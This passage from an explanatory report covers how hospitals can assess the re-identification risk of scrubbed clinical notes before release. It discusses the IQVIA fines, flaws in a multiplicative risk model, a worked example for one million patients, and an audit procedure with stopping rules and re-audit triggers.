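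The guidelines also warn hospitals against relying on attackers' lack of motive, which is hard to demonstrate and may change. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards, but it carries less weight than a legal prohibition. Whether the notes are personal data for the recipient also depends on its relationship with the hospital. If a technology firm processes the notes on the hospital's behalf, they are personal data for the firm as well, because the hospital can identify the patients. If an independent institute uses them for its own research, the test is whether the institute itself could identify the patients.

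### The fines against IQVIA

IQVIA analyzes health data for drug companies and researchers. In September 2026 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. IQVIA had called the data anonymous, but according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Garante found that someone with reasonably available means could single out a patient and possibly identify them. Each patient had a persistent code that linked their diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations over time, and the database also included their birth year, sex and location.

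The records came from an add-on to the doctors' practice software. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IQVIA paid for the software and the doctors used it free of charge. The add-on did not strip out identifying details that doctors had typed into free-text fields. According to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026), IQVIA had not checked what the add-on extracted. The database therefore contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, and health data for about 3,080 of them.

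That is 0.34% of the patients, about one twenty-seventh of what a 0.09 limit would allow. The comparison is loose because a count of exposed patients is not a probability of re-identification. The persistent code was also enough to make the data personal, even without the names. Still, a hospital could not have defended this database in Europe by citing a low average.

IQVIA had commissioned two risk assessments from a company in its own group, and both rated the risk as low. It also cited a result based on k-anonymity, which measures how many people share the same values. The Garante objected that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, so the others may still single a person out. It also held that the ability to re-identify people is enough, whether or not the company meant to use it. IQVIA has 120 days to bring the database into compliance if it wants to keep using it, or it can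 have the doctors anonymize the records independently. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company has reserved the right to appeal.

France's regulator had already fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports that the company failed to respect safeguards for two data warehouses, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies. In that case too, IQVIA argued that the data were anonymous and the regulator rejected the argument, according to GRC Report's *France’s Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA’s Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*.

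Scrubbed notes can have the same weakness. If a hospital gives each patient one code or surrogate name across all their notes, the notes become more useful for research, but they also form the kind of long, linked history that the Garante objected to.

### Multiplying leak, recognition and access

Ford and colleagues offer a way to combine the scrubber's performance with the protection around the data. They multiply three probabilities:

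risk = P(leak) × P(attacker recognizes the leak, given a leak) × P(attacker gains access, given a recognizable leak)

They take the first factor, 0.01 to 0.03, from published recall scores. They put the second near zero when surrogates surround a leaked identifier, citing two studies in which even clinicians looking at their own patients' notes could hardly ever pick out a real identifier. They argue that the third is also near zero if the text stays in a secure data environment.

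In such an environment, researchers work with the data on the custodian's computers and cannot take copies away. They need an approved project, training, and an agreement signed by their employer. The custodian can prohibit them from bringing in other datasets, check their results before anything leaves, and revoke access at any time. An attacker would have to get past these controls and then find a usable leak.

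The record so far supports them. Ford and colleagues know of no patient in the UK who has been identified or harmed through shared health data. They also cite a US study covering 2019 to 2021, when more than 90 million health records were leaked or hacked. It found no instance of re-identification or harm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who loses a job or an insurance policy may never learn that a leaked record was the reason. Some of the paper's authors also work for the operators of the two secure environments it presents as models of good practice.

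Multiplying the factors is valid as long as each one is measured under the conditions set by the ones before it. The estimates were not measured this way. Published recall comes from one set of notes, recognition comes from another, and nobody has measured access. If the factors depend on each other, multiplying separate averages can give the wrong answer. For example, scrubbers tend to miss rare surnames, which are also the easiest to recognize. Hospital staff are more likely than strangers to have access, and in Carrell's 2020 experiment insiders also found more of the leaks than outsiders did.

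The near-zero recognition figure is also out of date. Carrell's readers found 27% of the leaks on average, and an earlier attack with a trained tagger exposed 68%. If the sanitizer uses placeholders, the probability of recognizing a leak is close to one.

The model omits quasi-identifiers. Ford and colleagues explain that the risk from quasi-identifiers cannot be calculated for free text, because the number of facts varies between documents and is unknown until someone has read or structured the text. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a formula, but the formula then assigns no risk to a note without a leak. If the scrubber had caught "kowalcyzk", the formula would put Marian Kowalczyk's risk at zero, despite everything else in her note. This part of the estimate has to come from the attacks in the earlier sections.

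### A decision for one million patients

Suppose a hospital wants to release the notes of a million patients, with surrogates in place of the identifiers it found. Its tests show that 3% of patients have at least one leak, and an attacker would recognize 30% of the leaks. If the hospital publishes the notes, anyone can read them and the access factor is 1:

0.03 × 1,000,000 × 0.30 = 9,000 people

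The risk per patient is 0.009, a tenth of the 0.09 limit. The limit is generous here, since the leak rate could rise to 30% before the release failed.

If the notes stay in a secure environment and a hostile person has a 1% chance of getting in, the risk falls to 0.009%, or 90 people on average. Because an intruder would reach all the notes at once, that average combines a 99% chance that nobody is exposed with a 1% chance that 9,000 people are. The risk also depends on the period the 1% covers. If it is 1% per year, the chance of at least one intrusion over ten years is 9.6%.

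| | Public release | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated risk per patient | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Expected number of people | 9,000 | 90 |
| Limit of 0.09 | Pass | Pass |
| US expert determination | Hard to defend as "very small" | Easier to defend, if the expert accepts the 1% |
| European anonymity | Fail | Probably fail for researchers who can read the leaked names |

The last entry follows from how the EDPB treats access. Security controls can rule out people without permission, but the hospital must still consider what authorized users could do, and their access factor is 1. The notes would probably remain personal data inside the environment, so the hospital would need a legal basis for research on them.

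The estimate of 9,000 recognized leaks depends heavily on the 30% recognition rate. At the 68% that Carrell's tagger achieved, the estimate would be 20,400, and with placeholders it would approach 30,000. But only 3 of the 13 leaks in the Yellow Card reports could have identified someone, and at that rate the 9,000 would shrink to about 2,100. All of these results pass the 0.09 limit.

Dependence between the factors can change the risk for particular patients. Suppose one patient in ten has a rare surname. The scrubber leaks the names of 12% of these patients and 2% of the others, which still averages 3%. An attacker would recognize 84% of the rare names and 24% of the common ones, which averages 30% over all patients. The risk is then 10.1% for patients with rare surnames and 0.48% for everyone else, and the expected number of patients identified is 14,400 instead of 9,000. The average risk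 is still below the limit, but the 100,000 patients with rare surnames are each above it.

The hospital should not publish these notes. Nine thousand people is too many to expose for a benefit that most researchers could get inside a secure environment. Keeping the notes in such an environment is defensible if attacks using quasi-identifiers also reveal little and the hospital fixes the known leaks.

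### An audit with stopping rules

The hospital has to set the limits first, because after seeing each result it could be tempted to change the rules for the next one.

1. Define the harm and the attackers. The hospital writes down who might obtain the data, what they already know, and whether learning a diagnosis counts as harm or only naming a patient. It then sets a maximum leak rate per patient and a maximum number of people exposed, for each group as well as overall. If a simple search already identifies someone, the audit stops here until the hospital has dealt with the cause.
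2. Freeze the scrubber. This covers the software, the model, the prompt, the name lists and the settings. If a hosted model can change without notice, the hospital needs a fixed version or a different model.
3. Draw the samples at random from the batch meant for release, divided by note type. The hospital should draw several at once and lock all but one away for later rounds. If a group is too small to support its limit, its notes do not go out.
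4. Score the scrubber against the answer key, then read a sample of its output. The upper confidence limit has to be below the maximum. If it isn't, the next step is a fix, because attacking text that has already failed wastes money.
5. Attack the text, and the trained model too if that is what the hospital will release. One confident and correct identification by an outsider stops a public release.
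6. Fix the cause of each failure and rerun the new version on the whole batch.
7. Retest on notes that nobody has used. After a fixed number of failed rounds, the hospital gives up on this form of release.

The attack team should be independent, unlike the assessors IQVIA hired from its own group. In the eye-drop test, the attackers reported only summary figures to the sponsor, so the sponsor never learned whom they suspected. UK guidance calls this exercise a motivated intruder test. Branson and colleagues explain that the intruder should have no specialized knowledge and should spend a few hours on each record. They add that an intruder may start with a person, such as a neighbor, and look for them in the data, or start with a record and search the outside world for its subject. The team should also use a language-model agent that can search the web.

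### Why each retest needs fresh notes

A hospital that fixes its scrubber's errors on a test set and then scores the same notes again is measuring how well it fixed those errors. Suppose the test set has 1,000 identifiers and the scrubber misses 20, a recall of 98%. The developers add a rule for each miss, and the next score is 100%. If the new rules catch only half of the misses in the other notes, recall there rises to 99%. The hospital would then believe that no identifiers remain when one in a hundred does.

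Choosing the version with the highest test score has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at the errors. If ten versions all have a true recall of 98% and their errors are unrelated, the highest score on a test of 1,000 identifiers will be about 98.7% by luck. In practice, versions of one scrubber share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

Even when each round uses fresh notes, a scrubber can pass by luck. A scrubber whose recall is just at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent rounds. A hospital that allows five rounds should therefore use 99% confidence in each, which keeps the overall chance below 5%. To show a recall of 99%, each round then needs 459 identifiers without a miss instead of 299.

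### What the audit report must state

Both legal systems expect a written record, and the EDPB wants organizations to keep the documentation, including the tests, after the anonymization is finished. For a reader to judge the decision, the report needs at least:

- the exact version of the scrubber, with its prompt and settings, and the batch it processed
- the harms, attackers and recipients considered, and the limits set in advance
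- how the testers drew the sample and built the answer key, with the number of patients as well as identifiers
- recall by type and the leak rate per patient, with confidence limits and results for the worst group
- each attack's success rate, the list of candidates it used, its cost and the result expected by chance
- every failed round, and what changed after it
- which risk factors somebody measured and which are assumptions
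- who did the work, who paid for it and when the approval expires

The seventh item would change how people read a risk such as 0.009%. Two of the three factors in that figure might come from tests, but the 1% for hostile access is a guess, and it makes the result a hundred times smaller. A report should first give the 0.9% risk calculated without that guess.

### When to audit again

US law does not require a de-identification determination to have an expiry date. Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* notes that a determination does not expire but may need review as technology and available information change. Some experts therefore certify data for a limited time, as US officials acknowledge in Fierce Healthcare's *OCR no fail safe for de-identifying patient info*. An expiry date is a useful backstop, but several events should trigger a new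 audit sooner.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt, name list or setting in the scrubber | Scoring and reading on fresh notes, for every type of identifier |
| New note template, clinic or record system | Scoring on a sample of the new notes |
| New recipient, or a plan to link the notes to other data | The attacks, with what the recipient knows |
| A stronger public model or a better published attack | The attacks, on text already released as well as new text |
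| A breach that exposes related data | The attacks, with the exposed data as background knowledge |
| A user finds a leak | A search of the whole batch for the same kind of leak |

A model update that looks like an improvement can still cause new leaks, as the Oxford team's retrained tool did with names. A new template is easier to overlook because the scrubber itself hasn't changed.

Stronger attackers also threaten data that passed an earlier audit, so the EDPB recommends building in a safety margin. If an earlier release becomes unsafe, a hospital can close a secure environment or tighten its rules, but it can do very little about copies of a public file.

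### If the data fail

Restricted access is usually the best fallback because it keeps the clinical text intact. Ford and colleagues describe one environment in south London, which uses data from a mental health service for about 1.3 million residents and has supported more than 300 publications. Restricted access requires staff and computing, and it causes delays. Its protection also stops once a model leaves the environment, so the custodian should test any model trained there before a company takes it away.

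Researchers often need only facts from the notes, such as a diagnosis or a drug dose. In that case, the hospital can use software to extract those facts on site and release them as a table without free text. A table can still identify people, but the hospital can at least calculate how many patients share each combination of values. A table does not help a developer who wants a model to learn how doctors write.

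A hospital might be able to release synthetic text instead of its real notes. It can train a generator on the real notes, or ask a general language model to invent notes without seeing any. Notes invented without seeing real ones put none of the hospital's patients at risk, but they may lack the misspellings, odd abbreviations and rare illnesses that make real notes difficult. A generator trained on real notes should imitate them more closely, and for that reason it may also reproduce parts of them. The EDPB applies its inference criterion to both synthetic data and AI models, so the hospital has to test the generator's output with attacks before treating it as anonymous. Checking only for leftover names would miss a real patient's history that appears under an invented name.

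The last option, not training on the notes at all, is right if the planned model would be public, the patients are few or unusual, and the attacks keep finding them. But Ford and colleagues point out that research on structured fields alone neglects specialties such as psychiatry, where most of the information is in free text. One patient representative called the failure to use such text an "atrocious waste". Ford and colleagues propose a databank of notes that patients have agreed to donate. These patients would have accepted the remaining risk themselves, though consent would not make their notes anonymous, and they may differ from patients who don't volunteer.
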